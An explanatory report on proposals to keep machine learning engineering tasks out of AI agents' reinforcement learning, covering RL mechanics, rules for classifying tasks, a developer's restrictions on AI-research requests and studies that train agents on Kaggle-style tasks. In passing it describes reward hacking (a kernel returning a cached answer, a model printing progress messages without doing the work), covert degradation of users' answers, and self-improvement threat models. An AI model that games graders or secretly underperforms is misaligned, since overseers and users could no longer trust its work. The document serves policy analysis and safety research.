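# Excluding machine learning engineering tasks from the reinforcement learning of AI agents

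## What an exclusion would leave out, and why it has been proposed

AI agents are language models that work over many steps with tools. They open files, run programs, read the output and choose the next step. Developers teach much of this skill by trial and error, using a method called agentic reinforcement learning. They collect many tasks that a computer can grade, let the model attempt each one many times, and adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Some of the tasks are machine learning work, such as training an image classifier or speeding up the code that runs a model on a graphics chip (GPU). An exclusion rule would keep those tasks out of the collection. It is meant to slow how much AI systems help build their own successors, while developers continue training agents for other work.

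### How a model learns from one task

To train a model to fix a bug in an open-source program, a developer packages the bug report with a request to fix it, tools such as a text editor and a command line, a sandbox, and an automatic grader. The sandbox is an isolated computer holding a copy of the code. The package is called an environment, and the grader is its verifier. SWE-bench, a benchmark described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, has this form. The model receives a real codebase and a real bug report, and its change has to pass the project's own tests. SWE-bench is meant for measuring models, but developers can build training environments in the same way from other code.

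A program called the scaffold gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. It may also store the model's notes and select which attempt to extend next. The model looks for the faulty function, edits it, runs the code, edits again and eventually stops. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The verifier then runs tests that were hidden from the model and returns a score, such as 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.

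The score changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In one common method the developer runs a group of rollouts on the same task and compares each score r with the group's average:

A = r − average(r)

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts pass. The average is 0.25, so each success has an "advantage" A of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the successful rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the failed ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Over many thousands of environments, useful habits such as reproducing a bug before changing the code become more frequent, though nobody wrote them down as rules. If all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. The model must therefore already be able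 to succeed occasionally when the run starts.

In a machine learning engineering task, by contrast, the agent might get a folder of labelled photographs and have to write a program that labels new ones. The sandbox needs a GPU, because the agent will train a second, smaller model inside the rollout, look at its errors and train it again. The verifier compares the predictions with labels that the developer held back, and the score is an accuracy such as 0.91, whereas the bug fix earned a pass or fail. A rollout can take hours of computing. Competitions on the website Kaggle have this format, and researchers use them to measure agents. They report a medal rate, which is the share of the competitions in a benchmark on which the agent's score would have earned a medal.

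Another task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or similar chip. The verifier checks that the rewritten kernel still gives correct outputs and then times it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a related test at every release. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This kind of scoring allows reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, a kernel can appear very fast because it stores the answer from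 an earlier call and returns it without computing anything.

All of these are machine learning engineering tasks because each produces a trained model, an experiment, a training pipeline, or faster code for training or running models. The bug fix is not one, unless the bug is in that kind of code. Training updates the weights in the same way for every task, so an exclusion rule requires no new training method, and the developer can simply remove some environments from the collection and train on the rest.

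### The one stage that the rule touches

Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's development. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, including machine learning papers, textbooks and a great deal of code. Post-training follows, and it includes agentic reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". Staff and customers begin to use the model at deployment, after these stages. Developers have shifted effort toward the later training stages. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes a shift in frontier training data "from static text to purpose-built environments". A rule about environments would have had little effect when models learned almost entirely from text.

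An exclusion rule only removes graded practice at machine learning engineering from the reinforcement learning stage. Machine learning papers stay in the pretraining data, which a separate proposal from 2023 would have filtered. Customers may still ask the finished model to train a classifier, and the developer's own researchers may still use it to help build the next model.

### Why anyone would want this

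*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can take over parts of each. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems produce software improvements that yield more capable AI systems, which then produce further improvements. Automated researchers could also work around the clock in as many copies as the available chips allow.

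In 2024 a group of international scientists called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) starts from that call and describes two ways self-improvement could become rapid. Agents might improve the algorithms they are built on and so become better at improving algorithms, or they might learn from training data they generate and so become better at generating it. Clymer and colleagues call both hypotheses speculative. If either came true, they expect safety testing and government responses to fall behind, and a stolen model could keep improving under the thief's control.

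There is good evidence that AI already does much of the labour. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thinks this increase overstates the gain in productivity. Kernels are a particularly direct example. In a video that Anthropic made for investors in November, transcribed by the software developer Willison (2026), a co-founder says that moving to a new type of chip used to occupy dozens of engineers for months. The co-founder says that a Claude model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days and ported or wrote nearly all of the kernels. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that another co-founder, Jack Clark, sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

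It is harder to establish whether all this labour makes AI progress much faster. In June 2026 Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI, and did not find one. It also judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff, especially senior staff. Experiments also need chips, and Chan and colleagues list a shortage of computing power as one factor that could dampen the acceleration, though they think at least some speed-up is plausible. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, similarly finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far capabilities would accelerate as a result.

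An exclusion would mostly withhold skill at carrying out experiments. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that people are still better at choosing which experiments are worth running. Graded practice can most easily build the first skill, because a well-specified experiment has the fixed goal and measurable result that a training environment needs. Withholding that skill may still matter a lot, since Anthropic describes most progress in AI as incremental work in which developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

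### Two broader proposals

The closest published proposal is *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note dated 26 January 2026 by William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought. It responds to plans that would place all frontier AI development inside a single international project. MacAskill would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a threshold of computation and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine learning research and engineering or chip design, or that can produce other potential catastrophes such as engineered pathogens. Other companies could keep training and selling large models that lacked these abilities. MacAskill singles out AI research because he thinks fully automating it would turn manageable progress into very rapid progress towards systems that people may not be able to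 control.

The note describes two legal forms. Companies might need a permit for any run above the threshold. A trusted company would get one by accepting oversight and agreeing not to pursue the automation of AI research. Alternatively, the law might forbid making a large model that meaningfully improves such automation, with no permit system. MacAskill calls the permit version more restrictive and the ban riskier. He expects enforcement to be feasible under either, since only a handful of companies can afford runs of that size, and inspectors could audit a model's abilities at intervals during training or work inside the company. He answers the objection that nobody can define the forbidden ability exactly by noting that fraud is illegal although no statute lists every form of it. He concedes that the list of forbidden abilities might miss something, and that third parties might add a forbidden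 ability to a permitted model by further training. An exclusion rule has the second problem too, because anyone who holds a model's weights could train it on the excluded tasks.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a different example in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues ways to check compliance with an international halt and takes no position on which research governments should prohibit. He mentions in passing that an agreement "might require" new models to be trained on data in which code makes up at most 5% of the tokens, and to score below some threshold on benchmarks of AI research ability. Inspectors would check the first requirement by sorting the training data into code and non-code, and the second by testing the finished model, probably after some extra training to bring out hidden ability. Scher adds that nobody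 can currently establish an upper bound on what a model can do.

Both ideas would restrict much more than an exclusion rule would. A 5% cap on code would weaken a model at every kind of programming, whereas an exclusion rule would leave ordinary software tasks in the training mix. MacAskill's restriction applies to an ability, however the model acquired it. A developer could remove every machine learning environment from training and still produce a model that is good at machine learning engineering. The developer would then be following an exclusion rule but breaching MacAskill's, and the model would also exceed Scher's benchmark ceiling. An exclusion rule is easier to state because it concerns what goes into training, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the resulting model's abilities.

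### What developers do at present

No developer appears to have said publicly that it leaves machine learning tasks out of reinforcement learning. The closest measures restrict how people use a finished model.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had safeguards against requests for help with frontier language model development, such as work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or AI chip design. In the version Willison quotes, the model still answered these requests, but Anthropic reduced its effectiveness without the user's knowledge, by altering the prompt or by other means. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible. In the revised design described in Anthropic's system card, a classifier detects such requests. In the company's apps, an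 older model then answers them and the user receives a notice.

The skill stays in the weights throughout, so the company can still use it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, objected that a lab that wants to slow self-improvement should bar itself from using its best model for frontier research, whereas Anthropic had restricted everyone else. (Howard does not want a slowdown.) Excluding the tasks from training would meet his objection, at least if the developer kept no separately trained model for its own staff. Anthropic has since limited itself too, but only by delaying its use of a skill the model already has. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit'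 on AI* (2026).

At least one leading developer has already tried to hold back a single skill during training while others advanced. In announcing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is less encouraging for an exclusion. It says that the company did not optimise the model for cyber work, and that whatever cyber skill the model has probably comes from general capabilities rather than targeted training.

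Researchers call this transfer, meaning improvement on a kind of task that was absent from the training. Machine learning engineering seems at least as likely as hacking to benefit from it, since so much of the work is ordinary programming. The model can also regain ability in other ways. Its pretraining includes the research literature, a scaffold can have it try hundreds of solutions at run time and keep the best, and an agent with access to chips can devise experiments and learn from the results. The effect of an exclusion therefore depends on how much skill the machine learning environments would have added to the starting model, and on how much of that skill can be gained through transfer and these other methods.

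## Which training tasks count as machine learning engineering

To exclude machine learning tasks from a training collection, a developer must first identify them. The collection may hold many thousands of environments, most of them programming tasks, and machine learning work is itself mostly programming. General coding benchmarks include some of this work. Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has a machine learning domain. SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long software tasks, includes machine learning engineering, and SWE-bench takes some of its bug reports from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. If training collections resemble these benchmarks, a developer could discard every environment labelled "machine learning" and still give the model a good deal of machine learning practice through those labelled "coding".

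Defining machine learning engineering by its product settles the easy cases, but it doesn't settle whether a climate simulation fitted to past temperatures is a trained model, or whether a script that removes duplicate records is part of a training pipeline. A written rule would need a test that gives two inspectors the same result for the same environment. The test could be based on a task's subject, the purpose of its product, or the effect of training an agent on the task.

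### Subject, purpose and effect

Under a subject test, a task counts if it involves training a model or running one, which engineers call inference. An inspector needs only the task's instructions, the files in the sandbox and the verifier's code, and doesn't have to know the developer's plans. Software could do much of the sorting by flagging any environment that loads PyTorch (a library for building and training neural networks), requests a GPU, or has a verifier that compares predictions with held-back labels. A person would then read the flagged environments.

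The test is too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. It excludes a task in which the agent predicts which patients will miss their appointments, although the result is no use to an AI developer. Read literally, it also excludes a web programming task if the website calls a language model to answer customers, because that is inference. Yet it keeps other tasks that teach the same skills as the excluded ones. For example, an agent can learn to divide a calculation among many processors by working on a simulation of air flow. A developer could even disguise an excluded task, such as writing a kernel for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word to the others. Attention consists of matrix products and exponentials, so the developer could describe the task in those terms without mentioning language models, and the agent would write the same kernel.

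An exclusion rule also has to define what counts as a model. A straight line fitted to ten points in a spreadsheet is technically a trained model, because its two parameters are learned from data. The rule could count only neural networks, but it would then still allow training on most Kaggle competitions that use tabular data, where entrants often do best with large sets of small decision trees.

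A purpose test would cover a task if its product would help to build frontier models, the most capable models of the day. This is closer to the reason for having a rule, which is concern about rapid progress in frontier models rather than in uses such as predicting missed appointments. MacAskill's proposal applies a similar test to whole training runs. The test is harder to apply to a single task, because nobody uses what the agent makes. Once the verifier has scored the agent's classifier, the developer deletes the sandbox. An inspector can only judge how people usually use products of that kind, which requires knowing how frontier developers prepare data, which libraries they use and what slows down their training runs. Developers keep much of this secret, so the inspector would depend on current or former staff.

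A more serious problem is that an agent can learn useful skills by making something the developer doesn't need. A frontier developer has no use for a small image classifier, but an agent training one practises noticing that a model has memorised its training data, finding out why the error has stopped falling, and deciding what to change next. Researchers use the same skills when they train language models. A purpose test would keep nearly all such exercises in training. It could also remove ordinary work, because frontier developers run databases, job queues and monitoring dashboards like any other company, and a faster version of any of these would help them slightly.

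An effect test disregards both content and intention. A task counts if training on it raises scores on benchmarks of AI research. The inspector needs the result of a controlled comparison for a group of tasks G:

effect of G = score after training with G − score after training without G

Both runs must start from the same model and use the same amount of computation. The comparison takes a lot of computation, and its results are noisy. If an agent attempts each of a benchmark's 75 competitions once and has a 40% chance of winning a medal in each, the standard error of its medal rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 75), or about 5.7 percentage points, assuming the attempts are independent. The standard error of the difference between two such agents is about 8 points, so an effect of 2 points would be too small to detect reliably. Reducing that error to 1 point would require about 4,800 attempts by each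 agent, or 64 at every competition, and a single attempt can take hours on a GPU. Chance differences between training runs would add to the noise. No inspector could do this separately for thousands of environments, so the test is only practical for large groups of environments.

The result of an effect test depends on how the inspector groups the tasks. If a collection holds a thousand similar exercises in debugging a training loop, removing one does not change the score, because the other 999 teach the same habits. Removing all of them might lower it considerably. The inspector would therefore keep all thousand after testing them one at a time, but might exclude them all after testing them as a group.

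The test would also cover a lot of ordinary programming, since practice at finding bugs probably helps an agent find bugs in training code. The rule would need to set a minimum effect to prevent this, and any figure would be somewhat arbitrary. If all the benchmark's tasks fit on one GPU, its scores would also be weak evidence of an agent's skill at repairing a training run on thousands of chips.

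Anthropic already uses a threshold based on effect, but applies it to whole models. It covers systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams in fields that include AI. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below the threshold in September 2026, and one of its two reasons was that it still saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) cites that estimate in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and disputes Anthropic's decision to keep the next model, Mythos 5.2, below the threshold. If outsiders and a developer can disagree about the effect of a finished model, they will probably also disagree about the much smaller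 effect of one group of training tasks.

### Ten tasks under the three tests

The table applies each test to ten tasks that a general collection might contain. The last column gives expected results, because an inspector would have to run the comparison to know the actual ones.

| Task | Subject: does it involve training or running a model? | Purpose: would the product help build frontier models? | Effect: would practice raise AI research scores? |
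|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle competition on tabular data | Yes | No | Likely, since some benchmarks use the same format |
| Fixing a bug in scikit-learn or PyTorch | Yes, unless the bug is in something like the documentation | PyTorch yes, scikit-learn rarely | Slightly, much like other bug fixes |
| Fine-tuning a small language model | Yes | The model no, the method perhaps | Likely |
| Writing an attention kernel | Yes | Yes | Likely, where the benchmark times kernels |
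| Optimising a database query | No | Rarely | Slightly, through general coding skill |
| Building a data-cleaning pipeline | Only if the data will train a model | Depends on the data | Somewhat, since most machine learning projects need clean data |
| Reproducing a paper | Only if the paper is about machine learning | Depends on the paper | Likely for a machine learning paper |
| Debugging distributed training | Yes | Yes | Unclear, if the benchmark uses only one machine |
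| Fitting a climate model | Not if it is a physical simulation, yes if it is a neural network | No | Somewhat, through practice at checking a fit against data |
| Tuning a compiler | Only if it compiles model code | Depends on the chip and the program | Perhaps, on kernel benchmarks |

The attention kernel is the only task that all three tests would probably exclude. The database query comes closest to a clear case for keeping, although a frontier developer with a slow database of training documents might disagree. Whether to exclude the other eight depends on the choice of test or on details of the task.

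The tests differ most in how they classify Kaggle competitions. A model that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription contributes nothing to a frontier model, so an inspector judging by purpose would allow the task in training. But researchers measure agents' machine learning skill on competitions of this kind, and practice on them would probably raise agents' scores. A developer could comply fully with a rule based on purpose and still train its model on hundreds of Kaggle competitions.

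The code for a data-cleaning pipeline may not show whether the task counts as machine learning engineering. A script that finds near-identical entries in a hospital's address list can, with small changes, find near-identical web pages in a pretraining set. An inspector who judges tasks by subject therefore has to check the instructions for how the data will be used. If the developer deletes that detail, the task passes inspection, and the agent still learns just as much from it.

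Whether fixing a bug in a software library counts as machine learning engineering can depend on the library. Many developers train language models with PyTorch, whereas people mostly use scikit-learn for smaller statistical models. An inspector judging by purpose would therefore treat the two libraries differently, although fixing a bug in either is much the same work. Reinforcement learning on these tasks mostly strengthens debugging skill, so excluding them would remove some good debugging practice from training and probably withhold very little machine learning skill.

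Long tasks are also hard to classify because machine learning may be only a small part of the work. An agent building an online shop might spend most of its rollout on the pages and the payment system, and a few minutes training a model that recommends products. A rule could exclude every environment that includes a machine learning step, or only those in which machine learning exceeds a fixed share of the work. The developer could also remove the step and keep the rest of the task, if the verifier still works without it.

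Purpose seems the weakest basis for an exclusion rule. The rule is meant to limit the skill that stays in the weights, but a purpose test examines the product, which is gone once the rollout ends. An effect test measures that skill but takes too many resources to use on each task. The most workable rule would probably list excluded subjects and name each borderline case, with occasional experiments on large groups of tasks to correct the list. For example, compiler tasks would be added if leaving them out of training considerably lowered an agent's kernel scores. The developer would still have to decide how broad the list should be. A list limited to language model training, kernels and distributed systems would leave the Kaggle competitions in training, while a broader one would also exclude work on neural networks for medicine and climate science.

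### Anthropic's line for Claude Fable 5

The only real public attempt to draw such a line applied to customers' requests to a finished model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against four kinds of request. Three of the safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a request triggered one of these, an older model answered and the user saw a notice. The fourth was the hidden safeguard against requests about "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model).

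Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, preserves the original passage. Anthropic could weaken an answer by altering the prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or fine-tuning a small number of weights. Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes a further sentence in which the company said it expected the model to behave almost the same, except that it would be less effective at developing frontier models.

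Anthropic feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", and it pointed out that its terms of service already forbid customers to develop competing models with Claude. These reasons concern a customer's purpose, but Anthropic's examples were subjects (pretraining pipelines, distributed training and chip design), and the classifiers in the revised design respond to topics. The reason for the mismatch is practical, since a classifier has only the text to work from and a customer who intends to break the terms will not say so. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interprets the passage as aimed at rivals, especially in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the South China Morning Post, thought that Chinese developers might find it "nearly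 impossible" to speed up their own work with the new model. Chinese users had previously found ways around Anthropic's ban on access from China, but a classifier that responds to the topic of a request works the same way wherever the user is.

For the same reason, it can affect people who aren't anyone's rivals. The passage set no size or budget above which a model counted as frontier. A firm that trains a small language model on legal contracts also needs a pretraining pipeline, and its questions about splitting the work across several machines may look much like a large developer's. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, made this kind of objection about medicine. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes posts in which Neyshabur imagined the model telling Alzheimer's researchers that it was "becoming a bit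 dumb" at the AI part of their work. Willison objected to the model silently giving worse answers about chip design.

Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, argued on behalf of people who build and study models outside the largest companies. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that few users would notice the restriction, but thought those few mattered because they help the rest of society understand AI. He said he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work. Most of his anger was about the secrecy. He called the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic had not simply built a classifier for AI research as well. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

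Anthropic reversed its decision on secrecy within a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, warning that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. On 11 June Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card with a description of the visible design, in which Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in the company's apps. Programs that called Fable 5 directly got a refusal with a stated reason, and their developers could choose to have another model retry the request. Anthropic also replaced the 0.03% estimate with a statement that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research.

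The subjects stayed the same, so the firm with the legal contracts gained little beyond knowing when it had received a weaker answer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would continue to downgrade some requests, partly because of the ban in its terms of service. Willison (2026), in *11th June 2026*, welcomed the visibility but would have preferred that the company drop the whole category.

### The safeguard since June

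The restriction is still in force. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers the current Claude Fable 5.2, describes it as applying to "a narrow set" of tasks. The page still gives distributed training and chip design as examples, but it drops pretraining pipelines and adds kernels for "certain non-standard chips". Anthropic does not explain the choice of chips. Limiting the category to unusual chips presumably spares many ordinary users, since a kernel for a common GPU can serve a game studio or a hospital as well as an AI developer. Flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 5. The classifiers also check the files, search results and stored notes that the model reads, so text that the user never typed can trigger the safeguards.

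Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, part of its documentation for programmers, defines the same category by purpose, as requests that could help develop competing AI models. It warns that "Benign machine learning work can also trigger this category." Anthropic charges customers for such a refusal even if it arrives before the model has written anything, but does not charge for cybersecurity refusals that arrive that early. It justifies the charge by the low number of false positives it measures in this category.

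The safeguard is much less prominent in later release documents. The June system card had a section on new safeguards, but the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 has none. In that card's introduction, Anthropic gives biology and cybersecurity as the examples of restricted fields. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presented Fable's safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz's commentary on the November system card likewise says that Fable 5.2 differs from the less restricted Mythos 5.2 mainly in those two fields.

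Anthropic advertises Fable's skill at machine learning. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, recommends the model for research loops that aim to "measure, try something, and improve". According to the page, the model improves machine learning metrics step by step and runs ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. Anthropic evidently regards most machine learning engineering as ordinary work that it is willing to sell, and restricts only a few specialised subjects that matter mainly to companies building very large models.

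A rule for excluding training tasks could be broader than the one Anthropic's classifiers apply to users' requests. The classifiers have to judge each request while a customer waits, and false alarms interrupt people's work. Someone inspecting training tasks can take days, read the hidden tests and question the people who wrote them. If the inspector removes a harmless task by mistake, the developer loses one exercise among thousands. However, a model that never practised machine learning engineering may be weaker at it for every user, including hospitals and climate scientists, whereas a customer whose request triggers Anthropic's safeguard can still ask Fable 5.2 about everything else.

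Copying Anthropic's current list into a training rule would remove comparatively little from training. The developer would drop environments about distributed training, chip design and kernels for unusual chips, but keep Kaggle competitions, fine-tuning exercises and paper reproductions, in which an agent practises running experiments.

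## What training on machine learning tasks adds

Several research groups have trained open models on machine learning tasks and tested them before and after. Their results are the best public evidence of how much skill models would fail to gain if developers excluded these tasks. The models have between 3 billion and 35 billion weights, whereas a large open model such as Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so the results may not hold for the leading developers' models.

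Most of the groups test on MLE-bench, which OpenAI built from 75 past Kaggle competitions. According to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), a person would need less than two hours for each easy competition and more than ten for each hard one. *Praxist* (2026) lists 22 competitions as easy, 38 as medium and 15 as hard. The easy ones form MLE-bench Lite, and most of the training studies report results only on those. With 22 competitions, a single medal changes the medal rate by 4.5 percentage points.

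MLE-Dojo is another collection of Kaggle tasks for both training and testing. Its HumanRank score is 1 − p/N, where p is the agent's position among N entries. An agent that places 100th out of 1,000 scores 0.9, or 90 on the scale most papers use.

### From scores to a training signal

The simple update from the bug-fixing example subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score. The usual method, called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's scores:

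A = (r − average(r)) / σ

If 2 of 8 rollouts pass, σ is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is 2.65, so the model learns more from a rare success. Dividing by σ also magnifies trivial differences. Eight classifiers with accuracies between 0.90 and 0.91 can have advantages as large as those of eight with accuracies between 0.1 and 0.9. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) omits the division because it makes a task's influence on the model depend on the task's difficulty.

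With either formula, a group whose rollouts all earn the same score gives no signal, and on hard tasks this happens often. Suppose the model passes a task with probability q, and the developer runs a group of G independent rollouts. They all pass with probability q^G and all fail with probability (1 − q)^G, so

P(no signal) = q^G + (1 − q)^G

For q = 0.1 and G = 8, this is 43%. If the model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, it is 92%. Increasing the group to 32 rollouts would cut the 43% to about 3%, but the developer would pay for four times as many rollouts.

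Machine learning tasks usually have graded scores, so rollouts get exactly the same score less often than on pass-or-fail tasks. But small models often fail to produce a valid set of predictions. If every rollout in a group fails this way and the verifier gives all such failures the same score, the group provides no training signal.

### Why the rollouts are expensive

An agent fixing a bug can usually run the tests in seconds, but one that has to train a model to check each change waits much longer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this delay at Meta in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. Running the agent's code once took an average of 196 seconds on the MLE-bench tasks they examined.

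The total execution time for one group is at most

G × T × c

where T is the maximum number of steps in a rollout and c is the average time per step. Zhou and colleagues train with G = 4 and T = 20. At 196 seconds per step, a single task could take 4.4 hours of execution, or a little over an hour with the four rollouts running side by side. The model needs many hundreds of such groups.

The chips that update the model can sit idle while rollouts finish. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *MLExpert* that under ordinary GRPO, their training process spent 88% of its time waiting for rollouts.

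### SandMLE: tasks that run in seconds

Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the delay to the size of the datasets. Their 60 original tasks, all from MLE-bench but outside the Lite group, average about 4 million examples each. They built a system called SandMLE, in which language models generate new tasks that are small from the start, because deleting most of the examples from the original tasks would have changed the test sets and made the medal thresholds meaningless.

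One of the original tasks is to identify animal species in photographs. A model acting as "data strategist" kept the structure of the problem, with 23 classes and a few far more common than the rest, but changed the subject to damage to city roads photographed from a moving vehicle. It also specified how blur would increase from frame to frame, and a hidden rule that assigns each image a type and severity of damage. A second model wrote a program that drew 147 artificial road images, labelled them by that rule, and trained simple baseline models whose scores set the medal thresholds. A third model wrote the verifier, and the last wrote the instructions for the agent.

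The system started with 1,200 task ideas and discarded those whose code failed repeatedly or whose thresholds were out of order, for example a silver threshold above the gold one. Zhou and colleagues used 848 of the remaining 912 tasks for training and 64 for validation. Each task has 50 to 200 examples. The average execution time fell from 196 seconds to 14, so a group of four rollouts needs at most 19 minutes of execution.

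The reward gives partial credit so that fewer groups end in a tie. A rollout can earn:

- up to 0.1 for using the required format for its reasoning
- 0.3 for producing a valid file of predictions
- 0.1 for beating the median threshold
- 0.2 more for reaching bronze, 0.2 more for silver and 0.1 more for gold

A well-formatted rollout that reaches bronze therefore earns 0.7. When Zhou and colleagues removed this partial credit and rewarded only the format and a gold medal, the 30-billion-weight model finished with a medal rate of 13.6%, no better than before training. With the full reward, it reached 27.3%.

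Zhou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, for 100 updates each. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model to imitate rollouts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 60 original tasks. During training the models worked in ReAct, a simple scaffold that alternates between reasoning and running code. The two larger models were then also tested in AIDE and AIRA, scaffolds that search among many candidate solutions. The table gives medal rates on MLE-bench Lite, with the number of medals in brackets.

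| Model | Scaffold | Before training | After imitation | After SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | ReAct | 13.6% (3) | 13.6% (3) | 22.7% (5) |
| Qwen3 14B | ReAct | 18.2% (4) | 18.2% (4) | 22.7% (5) |
| Qwen3 14B | AIDE | 27.3% (6) | 18.2% (4) | 31.8% (7) |
| Qwen3 14B | AIRA | 9.1% (2) | 13.6% (3) | 22.7% (5) |
| Qwen3 30B | ReAct | 13.6% (3) | 22.7% (5) | 27.3% (6) |
| Qwen3 30B | AIDE | 13.6% (3) | 13.6% (3) | 13.6% (3) |
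| Qwen3 30B | AIRA | 18.2% (4) | 13.6% (3) | 27.3% (6) |

The 30B model doubled its medal rate in ReAct, but only from three medals to six. Zhou and colleagues tested each model once and gave no error bars. In *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a trained model of the same size three times, and its medal rate had a standard deviation of 8.6 points, or nearly two medals. The 30B model's gain could easily be luck, even if it kept its original three medals and added three. If three results change at random, all three improve one time in eight.

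The table as a whole is more convincing than any one row. The seven combinations of model and scaffold won 25 of a possible 154 medals before SandMLE training and 37 after it, and none won fewer afterward. All seven were tested on the same 22 competitions, so their results are not independent. The 30B model won three medals in AIDE both before and after training, although Zhou and colleagues write that the trained models did better in every scaffold.

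Results on 62 MLE-Dojo tasks are similarly uneven. In MLE-Dojo's own scaffold, training raised the 30B model's HumanRank score from 29.1 to 38.6. In AIDE, the 14B model's score rose only from 37.7 to 37.9. Imitation lowered the 30B model's score in the MLE-Dojo scaffold to 7.3, mostly because the model stopped producing valid submissions. It had apparently learned habits that suited only the scaffold Claude had used.

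A quarter of the synthetic tasks concern healthcare, and most of the others are about shops, factories, IT and similar fields. A rule that excluded tasks by their purpose would probably allow nearly all 848 of them, yet training on them seems to have improved general machine learning skill.

### Training on one competition at a time

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) kept the real competitions and changed the training method. They started with Qwen2.5-3B, which has only 3 billion weights, and ran into two problems.

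One was that training favoured programs that finish quickly. To save time, many machines run rollouts at once and each sends in its result as soon as it is ready. In an hour, one machine can finish 3,600 one-second programs but only six that take ten minutes, so the fast programs dominate the updates. On a competition about classifying requests for free pizza, the model settled on a logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower method scored 0.65. Yang and colleagues multiply each update by the program's running time Δt:

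weight of an update = Δt × A

A program that takes 600 times as long to run appears about 1/600 as often, so counting its updates 600 times as much cancels the difference. This "duration-aware" update improved the best solutions by 3.9% on average.

The other problem was that programs got the same score whether they crashed while saving their predictions or could not load the data. Yang and colleagues add partial credit. A program that fails starts at −10 and gains 0.1 for each stage it completes, such as loading the data or training the model. A separate copy of the original model, which training never changes, inserts the print statements that show which stages ran. If the model in training wrote those statements, it could learn to print "loaded data" without loading anything. Partial credit improved the best solutions by 22% compared with ordinary training.

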